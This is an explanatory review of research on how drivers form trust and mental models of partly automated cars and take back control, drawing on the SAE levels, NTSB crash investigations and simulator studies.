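# Drivers' trust in automated cars: mental models, alertness and the return of control

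## What partly automated cars do and what they ask of the driver

A partly automated car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself for some of a trip and needs a person to drive the rest. Most systems require the driver to watch the road the whole time, but a few let the driver read or answer email until the car signals them to take over. With both kinds, the driver has to take back the controls at some point, sometimes with several seconds' notice and sometimes with none. Whether that goes well depends on what the driver believes the car can do, whether they are awake and watching the road, and how they steer and use the pedals in the first moments.

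### Who has to notice that something is wrong

Carmakers and regulators sort these systems on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The current edition, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ most clearly in who must notice that something is wrong.

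At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches for hazards and automation mistakes and steps in when needed. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver may look away. The car's sensors and software must detect when those conditions are ending or part of the system has failed, and the car must issue a takeover request, the signal that the driver has to resume control. According to the SAE table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the Level 3 user must still respond to a request in good time and stay receptive to failures in the vehicle itself, such as a burst tyre. At Level 4, high automation, the car must both detect problems and deal with them, and nobody on board needs to be ready to drive.

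Drivers need time to respond to a request to take over, so an earlier edition of the standard, from SAE International (2016), describes a Level 3 system as able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. The time budget is the time between the request and the moment the car can no longer drive itself. If nobody takes over, the car may carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), a Level 3 car may be able to do this in some places, such as beside a clear hard shoulder, but not in others. A Level 4 car must be able to do it without help.

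People often misunderstand two features of the SAE scale. A level applies to the function in use at the moment, so one car can offer Level 3 in a traffic jam and Level 2 on the open motorway. A level also describes the role the designers expect of the driver, whatever the driver actually does. If someone reads email while using a Level 2 system, the system is still Level 2 and the driver is neglecting the job. Carmakers also advertise "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", usually for hands-free driving or for systems that follow a whole navigation route. Neither is on SAE's scale, and the driver must watch the road with both.

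### What is on sale in late 2026

Level 2 systems are now mass-market products. By July 2026, 70.5 percent of new passenger cars in China had one, according to a ministry official in Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). The best-known American examples are Ford's BlueCruise, General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla charges $99 a month for its system, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026). Despite its name, the system needs an attentive driver throughout. In Germany, BMW's Motorway Assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. Mercedes-Benz plans to introduce a similar function there at the end of 2026 and in the United States during 2027, according to Ashby's *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (2026).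 Drivers using either system must stay ready to take over.

Carmakers have almost stopped selling Level 3 systems in the West. Mercedes brought its Drive Pilot to the United States in late 2023, for daytime use in heavy traffic jams on certain freeways in California and Nevada (Fortune, 2024). In January 2026 the company dropped it, at least for the time being, although it was the only such system American buyers could get (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). BMW's Personal Pilot L3 cost €6,000 and worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) attributes its withdrawal to expensive laser sensors and the few occasions on which a driver could use it. BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand (heise, *Autonomous Driving*). The facelifted 7 Series still had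 no Level 3 option in November, but BMW is still developing the technology (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*).

China, by contrast, is slowly introducing Level 3 cars. Its industry ministry approved the first two models in December 2025, and by mid-October 2026 a pilot fleet of one of them, the Arcfox AlphaS, had covered more than 150,000 km. Lambert (2026) reports in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* that Volkswagen is testing a Level 3 system in Hefei and hopes to deliver cars in 2027. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports that BYD has a permit to test at up to 120 km/h and has mentioned 2028 for commercial use.

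Most people who ride in Level 4 cars do so as taxi passengers, for example with the American operator Waymo. Tesla has begun inviting selected private customers to buy its two-seat Cybercab before federal regulators have decided whether it may use public roads. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot take over the driving.

The retreat from Level 3 in Europe and the United States leaves more drivers with the harder job of judging for themselves when to take over. BMW and Mercedes drivers who could once count on a takeover request in slow traffic now get a system that works at full motorway speed but doesn't guarantee a request. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a 2023 review of trust research, predicts that drivers' misconceptions will grow as systems become more reliable and work in more places.

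### One trip, stage by stage

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of a Level 2 system in use. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, examined two crashes of 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Both cars ran version 1.0 of BlueCruise, and later versions may differ.

The driver first steers onto a highway and switches the system on. Ford's BlueCruise starts only if it finds lane markings on both sides, the car is in the middle of its lane, and the driver is looking ahead and turning the wheel slightly. The driver may then let go of the wheel, provided the car is on a limited-access highway that Ford has approved for hands-free use and is going no faster than 80 mph (129 km/h). These kinds of limits make up a system's operating conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather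 and light for which its makers designed it.

The car now keeps its lane, its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. A camera on the steering column follows the driver's gaze. If the driver looks away from the road for 5 continuous seconds, a warning appears on the instrument panel, usually with a chime. If the driver keeps looking away, more insistent sounds and a vibration follow, and eventually the car brakes to walking pace or to a halt. All of these alerts respond to where the driver is looking and give no information about what is on the road.

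When the car is travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's cruise control is designed not to slow for stationary vehicles, meaning those the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford wanted to avoid needless sudden braking, because at long range the software can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car. The owner's manual warns in general terms that the system is no substitute for a crash warning, but it does not mention this limit. Collision warning and automatic emergency braking are separate systems and may still react, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect emergency braking of this generation to identify a stationary target with enough confidence at high speed in the dark.

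So the system can reach its limit without warning, and the driver then takes over only if they see the obstacle. In one of the two crashes, in San Antonio, Texas, the gaze monitor issued no alert in the last 5 seconds before impact, and neither the driver nor the car braked. Whether a collision warning sounded is unknown, because the module that should have stored it recorded nothing. Earlier on the same trip, BlueCruise had twice dropped from its hands-free mode to the mode that requires hands on the wheel. Both times it showed a message, and the driver's hands were back on the wheel within 2 seconds. A driver who has responded to messages like these could easily conclude that the car always gives one.

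With BMW's discontinued Level 3 system, a driver in a motorway jam could switch it on and turn to email. When the jam cleared and traffic sped up towards 60 km/h, the car approached the limit of its operating conditions and had to issue a takeover request while it could still drive. The driver then had to look up, make sense of the traffic and take the wheel. This required takeover request is what distinguishes Level 3 from Level 2, but it can only cover limits that the car's software can detect.

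The last stage, manual driving, is dangerous if the driver doesn't know it has begun. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* recounts how Kyle Shanahan, the head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, bent down to pick up his phone, thinking that the Tesla system he had used for years was on. It was off, and the car veered into oncoming traffic.

### Terms for the driver's side

Shanahan's mental model of the car was wrong. A mental model is the driver's picture of what the car can do, when it will fail and what it will do next. Drivers form this picture from the situations they have met. Someone who has only seen the car hold its lane through wide motorway curves may assume that it can do so on any curve.

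Trust is the driver's attitude that the car will do what is needed when the situation is uncertain and risky. For example, a driver nearing a bend in the rain may feel sure that the car will get round it. Reliance is how the driver acts on that attitude, such as by leaving both hands in the lap as the car reaches the bend. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) stresses that researchers can observe reliance but have to infer trust, and the two do not always match. A tired driver, for instance, may leave a system on without trusting it much. Overtrust is more trust than the car's performance warrants, undertrust is less, and calibrated trust matches what the car can do in the situation.

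Alertness is how awake and able to respond a driver is, while attention is what the driver is looking at and thinking about. A driver who is nodding off has little alertness, even while facing the road. Someone typing an address into the navigation screen may be wide awake but is not paying attention to the road. Equipment that detects one of these lapses can miss the other. The camera in the 2022 Ford Mach-E detects distraction but not drowsiness or intoxication. Ford has a separate drowsiness detector, but it relies on irregularities in the driver's steering, so it is useless while the car is steering.

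An override is a steering or pedal input by the driver that takes precedence over the automation. It can be accidental, as when a driver leans on the wheel while reaching for a dropped phone. An override doesn't always switch the system off. BlueCruise stays on when the driver steers, as long as the car stays in its lane, and it changes from hands-free to hands-required mode when the driver accelerates past 80 mph. A handback is the car's release of control to the driver, as when a Level 3 car stops steering at the end of a traffic jam once the driver has hold of the wheel.

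### Three ways a takeover fails

A driver who does not expect to be needed can be awake and looking at a stopped vehicle ahead, yet lose the seconds needed to avoid it while waiting for the car to brake. The driver's mental model of the car is wrong, and more alertness would not correct it.

In other cases the driver was asleep or not looking. In the second crash in the NTSB report, in Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. Drivers who expect the car to cope also have less reason to watch the road. The NTSB, for example, traced the San Antonio driver's distraction to overreliance on the automation.

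A driver can also see the danger, react in time and still crash because their steering or braking destabilises the car. Just before the Philadelphia collision, the driver of a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around the same stopped vehicles and missed them, but then lost control and hit the barriers. This can happen to a driver who has been steering all along, and one whose hands have been off the wheel for half an hour has to take up steering and make the same manoeuvre at once.

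Each of these problems needs a different remedy. A gaze camera can detect that a driver is looking at a phone, but not that a driver watching the road wrongly expects the car to brake. A clearer display might correct that expectation, but it would not help a driver who is asleep. Neither the camera nor the display helps when a driver wrenches the steering wheel while taking back control.

### Where the evidence comes from

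In a driving simulator, researchers can stage the same failure for every participant, but nobody can get hurt and few participants have had months to get used to the system. These researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, and *Trust in automated vehicles* finds that the methods often lack objectivity, reliability and validity. Surveys reach people who own and use these cars, but the results depend on memory and candour. Cameras in ordinary cars record what drivers do but not what they are thinking, and they seldom capture a crash. Crash investigators reconstruct a few cases in depth, but their reports cannot show how often the same behaviour ends without a crash. Federal incident data might help with this, but the NTSB considers the data probably incomplete. Each test of driver monitoring equipment applies to one car with one version of its software, and to lapses that a tester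 acts out. Models and rules for returning control need thresholds for when a driver is "ready", and the quality of those thresholds is limited by the studies used to set them.

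## Theories of trust, mental models and calibration

Most of the theory of trust in automation predates partly automated cars. Psychologists and engineers developed it by studying people who supervised process plants, paper mills, ships and aircraft. These operators watched equipment run well for hours and then had to step in when something went wrong. A driver using a Level 2 system has a similar job, usually with less training and less time to act.

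### The work that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why supervising automation is so hard. Designers who regard the operator of a plant as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, plus the new task of checking that the automation works. These tasks are often harder than the old job, and the operator gets less practice for them.

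Manual skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with few actions, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. A novice overshoots, and the process swings back and forth around the target. After a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. A takeover also tends to come when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. The operator also needs a feel for what the process is doing at that moment, and Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to develop it. Someone who has to take over immediately has very little information to act on.

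According to the vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Good automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. For example, a car that steers steadily against a softening tyre could hide the puncture from its driver. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

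Bainbridge was strictest about fast failures. If a process can fail within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build it. A Level 2 car closing on a stopped vehicle that it has not detected comes close to this case, but an attentive driver can see the vehicle ahead, and the safety of Level 2 depends on this.

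In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways this arrangement goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it badly. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help. Abuse is designers and managers automating a function without considering the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. Bainbridge's leftover tasks are an example, and Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

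There are many cases of both misuse and disuse of automation. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew did not step in before it ran aground. At one automated plant that Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which become more common when designers overlook how rare the real danger is. Suppose a car's software recognises 99 percent of stopped vehicles and mistakes 1 percent of roadside signs for stopped vehicles. If the car passes 1,000 signs for every stopped vehicle, it brakes needlessly about ten times for each time it brakes correctly. Many drivers would switch the system off. Ford avoided this problem by having its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles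 at high speed. This removes a cause of disuse, but drivers who don't know about the limitation may misuse the system by relying on it to brake for a stopped vehicle.

### Trust between belief and behaviour

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, used trust to explain part of why people misuse and disuse automation. In their account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, which is an attitude towards it. Trust then shapes an intention, which may lead to behaviour. For example, a driver believes that the car can detect stopped vehicles, feels confident in it, intends to leave the system on through roadworks, and does so. The confidence is trust, and leaving the system on is reliance. Trust does not always lead to reliance, for instance when someone trusts the automation and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on.

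Trust matters most when people cannot fully understand the machine, and nearly everyone who drives an automated car is in that position. Lee and See divide the information that trust is based on into three kinds: performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A driver who has only performance information, such as that the car has braked every time so far, can do little except expect it to keep braking. Process information, such as that the cruise control ignores objects it has never registered as moving, lets a driver predict a failure without having seen one. Trust based on only one kind of information tends to be fragile.

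People seldom decide how much to trust a machine by reasoning step by step. Lee and See argue that trust also comes from analogy, when someone puts a machine into a familiar category or learns its reputation from others, and from feeling, which influences reasoning more than the reverse. A driver who thinks of a car as "self-driving" will expect from it whatever that category suggests. These expectations may work well enough on normal days but can fail in unusual situations.

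The aim of calibrating trust goes back to Bonnie Muir's work in 1987. Kraus et al. (2019) use her idea in their research on automated driving in *The more you know*. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) summarises Muir's advice to designers, which is to make it easier to perceive how trustworthy the machine is, give people explicit grounds for adjusting their criteria, help them decide which functions to hand over, and correct trust that has settled at the wrong level.

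Muir also predicted that trust in machines, like trust between people in close relationships, grows in stages, from predictability to dependability to faith. Muir's later experiment with Neville Moray (1996) found the reverse order, with faith coming first. Lee and See's explanation is that participants had read a description of what the automation was for before they had seen much of its performance. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an atlas of repeated experiments, records one attempt to replicate the 1996 result, by a different Lee and colleagues (2021), and lists it as failed. In that replication, undergraduates ran a simulated pasteurising plant, and dependability governed their trust throughout.

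There is no good evidence for a fixed order of stages. In Lee and See's explanation, the order depends on which information reaches a person first. For example, a car buyer usually sees the system's name and advertising before experiencing its braking.

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 experiments from 101 papers and divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as rain or an overtaking manoeuvre, and on the driver's self-confidence at the time. Learned trust comes from what the person has heard about the system and from using it. *Trust in automated vehicles* argues that the model does not separate situational from learned trust clearly enough, because drivers learn through situations, and that researchers have used the two terms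 interchangeably. It proposes a simpler division between the expectations a driver brings to the car and the calibration that follows from using it.

### Right on average and wrong at the obstacle

Lee and See named three properties that describe how well trust matches a machine's capabilities. Calibration is the overall match between trust and capability. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right function at the right moment.

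An invented example shows why the overall match is not enough. Suppose a car has to steer or brake in 1,000 situations. It handles all 980 ordinary ones, but only 10 of the other 20, which involve stationary obstacles at night. Its overall success rate is 99 percent. For simplicity, the driver's trust is also a percentage here, although Lee and See define it as an attitude.

A driver who believes that the car is 99 percent reliable everywhere is exactly right on average. In ordinary traffic this driver is 1 percentage point too pessimistic, which does no harm, but at the obstacles the driver is 49 points too optimistic. The driver would expect 0.2 failures over the 20 obstacles, and the car produces 10.

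This driver's trust has no resolution, because it stays the same when the car's capability falls from 100 percent to 50 percent. Another driver, slightly uneasy in the dark, might trust the car 100 percent in ordinary situations and 95 percent at stationary obstacles. That driver's trust moves in the right direction, but it falls by only 5 points when capability falls by 50.

A driver's trust can lack functional specificity even after the driver notices a failure. Someone who sees the car fail to brake for a parked lorry may decide that the car is "bad at night" and grip the wheel on every dark bend, although its steering works perfectly there. This driver has judged the whole car by the one function that failed. Temporal specificity means that trust follows capability from moment to moment. While the car follows a moving lorry at night, full trust in its braking is justified. If the lorry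 changes lane and reveals a stopped car, only half as much trust is justified, and the driver has a second or two to adjust.

### How drivers learn, and why rare failures teach them little

*Trust in automated vehicles* describes calibration as a cycle. Before the first drive, a person has a mental model formed from the media, other people's accounts and their own disposition. That model sets an initial level of trust, which affects how much the driver relies on the car in a given situation. The driver then sees what the car does, judges whether relying on it was right, and corrects the mental model, and the cycle repeats in the next situation.

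On this view, experience should be measured by the number of different situations a driver has met rather than by hours or miles. A commuter who has driven the same stretch of motorway 200 times has met only a few. Drivers can also lose correct knowledge through this cycle. In a road study of adaptive cruise control by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), drivers first read about the system's limits in the owner's manual, but the limits they never met on the road dropped out of their mental models.

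The cycle depends on the driver seeing failures, which may happen rarely. If failures come at random, once every 1,000 miles (1,600 km) on average, the chance of driving *m* miles without seeing one is e^(−m/1,000). That is 61 percent over 500 miles and 37 percent over 1,000 miles, so more than a third of drivers would see no failure in 1,000 miles.

A driver would need to travel about 3,000 miles without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the car fails no more than once per 1,000 miles on average. If the car did fail at that rate, only about 5 percent of drivers would get that far without a failure, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that a car fails no more than a tenth as often would take ten times the distance.

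| Average distance between failures | No failure in 500 miles | No failure in 1,000 miles | No failure in 3,000 miles | Failure-free distance needed to be 95% confident of this rate or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 61% | 37% | 5% | about 3,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 95% | 90% | 74% | about 30,000 miles |

For someone who drives 1,000 miles a month with the system on, that is the difference between three months and two and a half years. Drivers of more reliable cars therefore have less chance to learn the car's limits through use.

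Drivers probably learn even less from real driving than the formula implies, and the first failure they notice may be a crash. Failures cluster in particular situations, and a driver who never meets those situations learns nothing about them, however far they drive. Careful drivers who brake early for a stopped car never find out whether the automation would have braked. A driver who is reading email at Level 3 doesn't see what the car does at all, which is why *Trust in automated vehicles* describes such activities as a possible barrier to calibration.

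The hypothetical car fails at half of all stationary obstacles at night, so five staged night-time encounters with such obstacles, on a test track or in a simulator, would produce at least one failure with a probability of 97 percent (1 − 0.5⁵). A driver would learn more about this weakness from these encounters than from thousands of miles of ordinary motorway driving.

Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion about industrial plants, arguing that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make the real system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

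A less reliable car isn't necessarily safer. The first car in the table fails ten times every 10,000 miles on average. If its wary drivers catch 95 percent of the failures, they miss one every 20,000 miles. The second car fails once every 10,000 miles, so its drivers could miss half of all failures and do no worse. Better automation reduces safety only if the share of failures that drivers miss grows by a larger factor than the number of failures shrinks, and the theory alone isn't enough to tell whether this happens.

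### Is calibration measurable?

Critics of this theory have a good argument about how trust is measured. Calibration is how well trust matches capability, yet *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of how ordinary users judge explainable AI, observes that much research still asks people for one overall rating of trust. This rating cannot distinguish the driver who believes "99 percent everywhere" from one who knows about the obstacles, because both may give the car the same high mark.

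Researchers can watch behaviour instead, but if reliance is their only evidence of trust, they cannot also use trust to explain reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are separate ideas that researchers measure in largely the same way, by varying how trustworthy a system is and recording how much people rely on it.

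One reply is to count decisions instead of measuring attitudes. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about lawyers using AI, recommends measuring how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. For the invented car, these two rates show something that a single score would hide.

| What the driver does | Correct actions left alone | Failures caught | Right decisions overall |
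|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 990 of 990 | 0 of 10 | 99% |
| Brakes at every stationary obstacle at night | 980 of 990 | 10 of 10 | 99% |

Both drivers make the right decision 990 times in 1,000. The first driver misses ten failures, and the second brakes unnecessarily ten times. Few people would call their performance equally good, so a useful measure has to keep the rates of the two kinds of mistake separate and give more weight to the dangerous kind.

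However, calculating the two rates requires observing failures, which are rare and dangerous on the road. The rates also don't show why a driver acted as they did. A driver who missed an obstacle may have trusted the car too much or may have been looking elsewhere. *Trust in automated vehicles* therefore recommends collecting several kinds of measure, such as questionnaires together with eye tracking, and repeating them over time. Researchers should also state how they characterise a "situation", since there is no agreement on when one begins and ends or when two count as similar.

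### Reliance without trust

People also rely on automation for reasons that have little to do with trust. Parasuraman and Riley list mental workload and risk alongside trust as influences on use, but warn that use is hard to predict because these factors interact and people differ widely. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) adds that operators may not recognise that they can choose between automatic and manual control, or may misjudge how useful each would be. A driver at the end of a long shift may know exactly how the car's automation fails at night and still leave it on, because driving is tiring and nothing is likely to go wrong.

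Lee and See can accept all this, since they never claimed that trust determines reliance. A more specific objection, noted in *Trust in automated vehicles*, is that their model builds on a general psychological theory of planned behaviour but omits one of that theory's core parts, a person's belief that they have control over what they are doing. In a car, this includes the belief that one could take back control and cope if the automation failed. A driver can judge the car correctly and still rely on it too much because they wrongly expect to rescue any failure in time. Better information about the car would not correct this misjudgement of their own ability.

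A trusting disposition does not always lead to careless monitoring. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who scored people on their general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers detected 53.4 percent of its failures, compared with 18.7 percent for the low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but say this needs further investigation. The result is a reason for caution about identifying risky drivers by asking how much they trust machines in general.

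### A moving target and a tired observer

Calibration also assumes that the car's capability is stable, but a software update can change overnight how a car brakes. Suppose an update lets the invented car handle 18 of the 20 obstacles instead of 10. A driver who had correctly learned to expect failure half the time would now trust it too little. If another update made the car worse, a driver with thousands of good miles would trust it too much and could not know this from experience, because all those miles were driven with the old software.

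Lee and See's theory can accommodate software updates, because temporal specificity already requires trust to follow changes in capability. But after an update, drivers cannot meet that requirement through experience alone. Somebody has to tell them what has changed, in terms of situations they will recognise on the road.

The limits of human attention are a harder problem, because calibrated trust gives drivers a good reason to watch the road but not the ability to keep doing it. A driver with a perfect mental model, who knows that the car will fail to handle half of all stationary obstacles at night, still has to notice each one, perhaps after an hour in which nothing has happened. Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies even to people who understand their equipment. Knowing the car's weak spots may help a driver watch more closely where problems are likely, such as near roadworks, but the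 driver still won't know when a car has broken down around the next bend.

### Proposals to go beyond calibration

Zhang, Liu and Butz (2023), in *Designing AI for Appropriation Will Calibrate Trust*, argue that trust is hard to calibrate because so many interacting factors can raise or lower it. They would begin instead by designing AI systems that people can use according to their own intentions. This idea transfers poorly to Level 2 cars, where the driver may intend to answer a message and the design has to prevent that.

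Chiou and Lee (Jessica Lee, not the John Lee of Lee and See) argue in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that most research assumes a person supervising a capable machine and focuses on what information to show that person and when. They accept that information matters but think it will not be enough in complex work, where people face uncertainty and conflicting goals whatever information the machine provides, and where more information can overwhelm them. They would study the person and the machine as a pair and look at the machine's responsivity, meaning its ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations.

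Their working criteria include whether the machine detects that its human partner has missed a signal, makes clear who is doing which task, and communicates its limits as they arise. A responsive car might detect that low sun was washing out the lane markings, slow down, and warn the driver that it could soon lose track of the lane. The driver would then need to remember fewer of the car's weaknesses.

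One objection is that responsivity is even harder to measure than trust. Chiou and Lee concede that critics want a more testable version of the relational view, and that they know of no instrument for assessing responsivity in human-machine systems, so they are building one. They grouped 15 issues known to arise when people work with machines under five criteria, and are checking them against published research before a trial with human participants. The US Department of Defense supports the project, and one criterion concerns what the machine should do when a commander's goals conflict with those of the person beside it. It is uncertain how much of this applies to everyday driving.

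Like takeover requests, responsivity is also limited because a car can warn only of problems that its software detects. The software could recognise low sun on the lane markings, but if it misclassifies a stopped vehicle as a road sign, the car gives no warning and the driver can rely only on knowing what it tends to miss.

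## Experiments on how drivers' trust rises and falls

In a study published in 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems tested whether what drivers hear about a car beforehand stops mattering after a few drives, as would be expected if they learn mainly by watching what the car does. They used adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, but cannot handle every situation.

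### What drivers hear first

Beggiato and Krems gave three groups of 17 people different descriptions of the same system. One description was correct, one left out problems that the drivers would later meet, and one included warnings about problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

According to *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, the dissertation that covers the experiment, the mental models of all three groups moved towards the correct description. Trust grew steadily in the correctly informed group and, from a lower starting point, in the group given needless warnings. In the group given the idealised description, trust kept falling and did not recover. All the groups used the same cruise control on the same road, so surprise at the system's limits probably caused the fall.

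The drivers also did a visual search task on a screen throughout each drive. Correctly informed drivers did this task more slowly when they approached a situation that the cruise control might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had met that kind of situation once. This difference matters more for safety than the trust scores do, because on a real road the first encounter with a limit can end in a crash. Drivers who had read the needless warnings were already less watchful by the second drive.

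Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, also measured trust in the road study where limits that drivers did not encounter faded from their mental models. The 15 novices read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Trust grew most on the first drive and less on each later one, following a power law of learning. It levelled off after the fifth drive, at 185 km or 3.5 hours, and did not decline afterwards.

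With the hypothetical car that fails once every 1,000 miles on average, 89 percent of drivers would cover those 185 km (115 miles) without seeing a failure, so most would have settled on a level of trust before the first one. Every participant had read the manual, so the study can't show how quickly trust settles in people who skip it.

### After a failure

A team at Ulm University in Germany measured trust often enough to see how single events affected it. In the first of two simulator experiments published in 2019, 31 people with an average age of 24 rode along a motorway in a Level 3 car while playing Tetris on a tablet. The car overtook other traffic seven times, and after each manoeuvre the simulation paused and the participants rated their trust from 1 to 7. Halfway through, 16 of them experienced a malfunction in which the car sounded an alert, switched on its indicator, slowed down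 and stopped on the hard shoulder. Everyone also received two takeover requests, one early in the drive and one at the end.

The second experiment had 47 participants in four groups, and the car made no takeover requests. The team told two groups that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors. These participants also experienced a malfunction and the resulting stop during practice. The other two groups learned only that the car would go into a safe mode if something went wrong. One prepared group and one unprepared group then had a malfunction on the main drive.

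| Event | Group | Trust before | Trust just after | Next rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request | No malfunction | 5.51 | 5.21 | 5.33 |
| First takeover request | Malfunction to come | 5.53 | 5.35 | 5.69 |
| Malfunction, first experiment | Malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second takeover request | No malfunction | 5.72 | 5.12 | 5.02 |
| Second takeover request | Earlier malfunction | 5.99 | 5.80 | 5.50 |
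| Malfunction, second experiment | Unprepared | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction, second experiment | Prepared | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

In the first experiment, trust recovered from the malfunction within one overtaking manoeuvre. By the seventh manoeuvre, trust did not differ significantly between people who had seen the malfunction and those who had not. Part of the initial drop may come from the questionnaire. The team used a longer version right after the malfunction, and trust also fell at that point, by 0.11, in the group that had no malfunction.

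The takeover requests also lowered trust, although a Level 3 car is working as designed when it issues one. Trust recovered after the first request but not after the second. However, trust was rated only once after the second request, again with the longer questionnaire, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have recovered after a few more miles.

Preparation seems to have prevented most of the dip without noticeably lowering trust beforehand. This agrees with Beggiato and Krems, whose correctly informed drivers also kept their trust when they met the system's limits. But the evidence from Ulm is weak, because the two relevant groups had only 11 and 12 people, and the team tested each group's dip separately instead of testing whether one was larger than the other. The prepared drivers also had both an explanation and a rehearsal, so either could explain the difference.

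Trust recovered within minutes in the Ulm experiment but never recovered among the drivers who had read the idealised description of cruise control. This is probably because the Ulm car failed once and then drove faultlessly, while the cruise control had the same limits on every drive. The Ulm car also dealt with its own failure. A driver whose Level 2 car heads for a stopped vehicle without braking gets no such reassurance, and these experiments don't show that trust would recover as quickly after that.

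### When takeover requests raise trust

*From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), a simulator study from South Korea, found that trust mostly rose and then levelled off, contrary to its title. Twenty-six students each practised one takeover and then received four more requests, for a disabled vehicle, roadworks, a motorway exit and a pedestrian crossing the road. They rated their trust after the practice and after each request. The half with the lower first scores gained 1.37 points on a seven-point scale by the third request, and the other half gained 0.69. Trust dipped slightly after the pedestrian request, but the change was not statistically significant.

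Takeover requests lowered trust in the Ulm study, while trust rose over successive requests in the Korean study. The timing of the questions can explain much of this difference. The Korean team asked about trust only after requests, so it could not have seen a drop at the moment of the request. If the Ulm team had kept only the ratings it took just after the two requests, trust in its malfunction group would also have appeared to rise, from 5.35 to 5.80, and trust in the other group would have appeared almost unchanged.

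An earlier simulator study by Gold and colleagues (2015) also found that trust rose after three takeovers in 20 minutes, although participants thought less of the car's safety benefits afterwards. People may come to trust a car that reliably alerts them when they need to take over, while learning that this happens more often than they had thought.

The 2025 study interprets the larger gain among the less trusting students as calibration. Some of that gain is probably regression to the mean, because people with an unusually low first score tend to score higher the next time, whatever happens in between. The study also had no independent measure of how much trust the simulated car deserved, so even if trust stopped rising, it could have settled at the wrong level.

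### Trust in one situation at a time

Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, measured trust separately in 12 situations rather than with one overall rating. Their participants were 106 employees of the Dutch road authority who had never driven or ridden in a Level 2 car. Each drove for about 20 minutes on public roads, and also rode as a passenger, in two cars from a fleet of 2016 Tesla, Mercedes and Volvo models. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 before the drive, straight after it and two weeks later.

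| Situation | Before | After | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane and distance in average motorway traffic | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| Curve on the motorway | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
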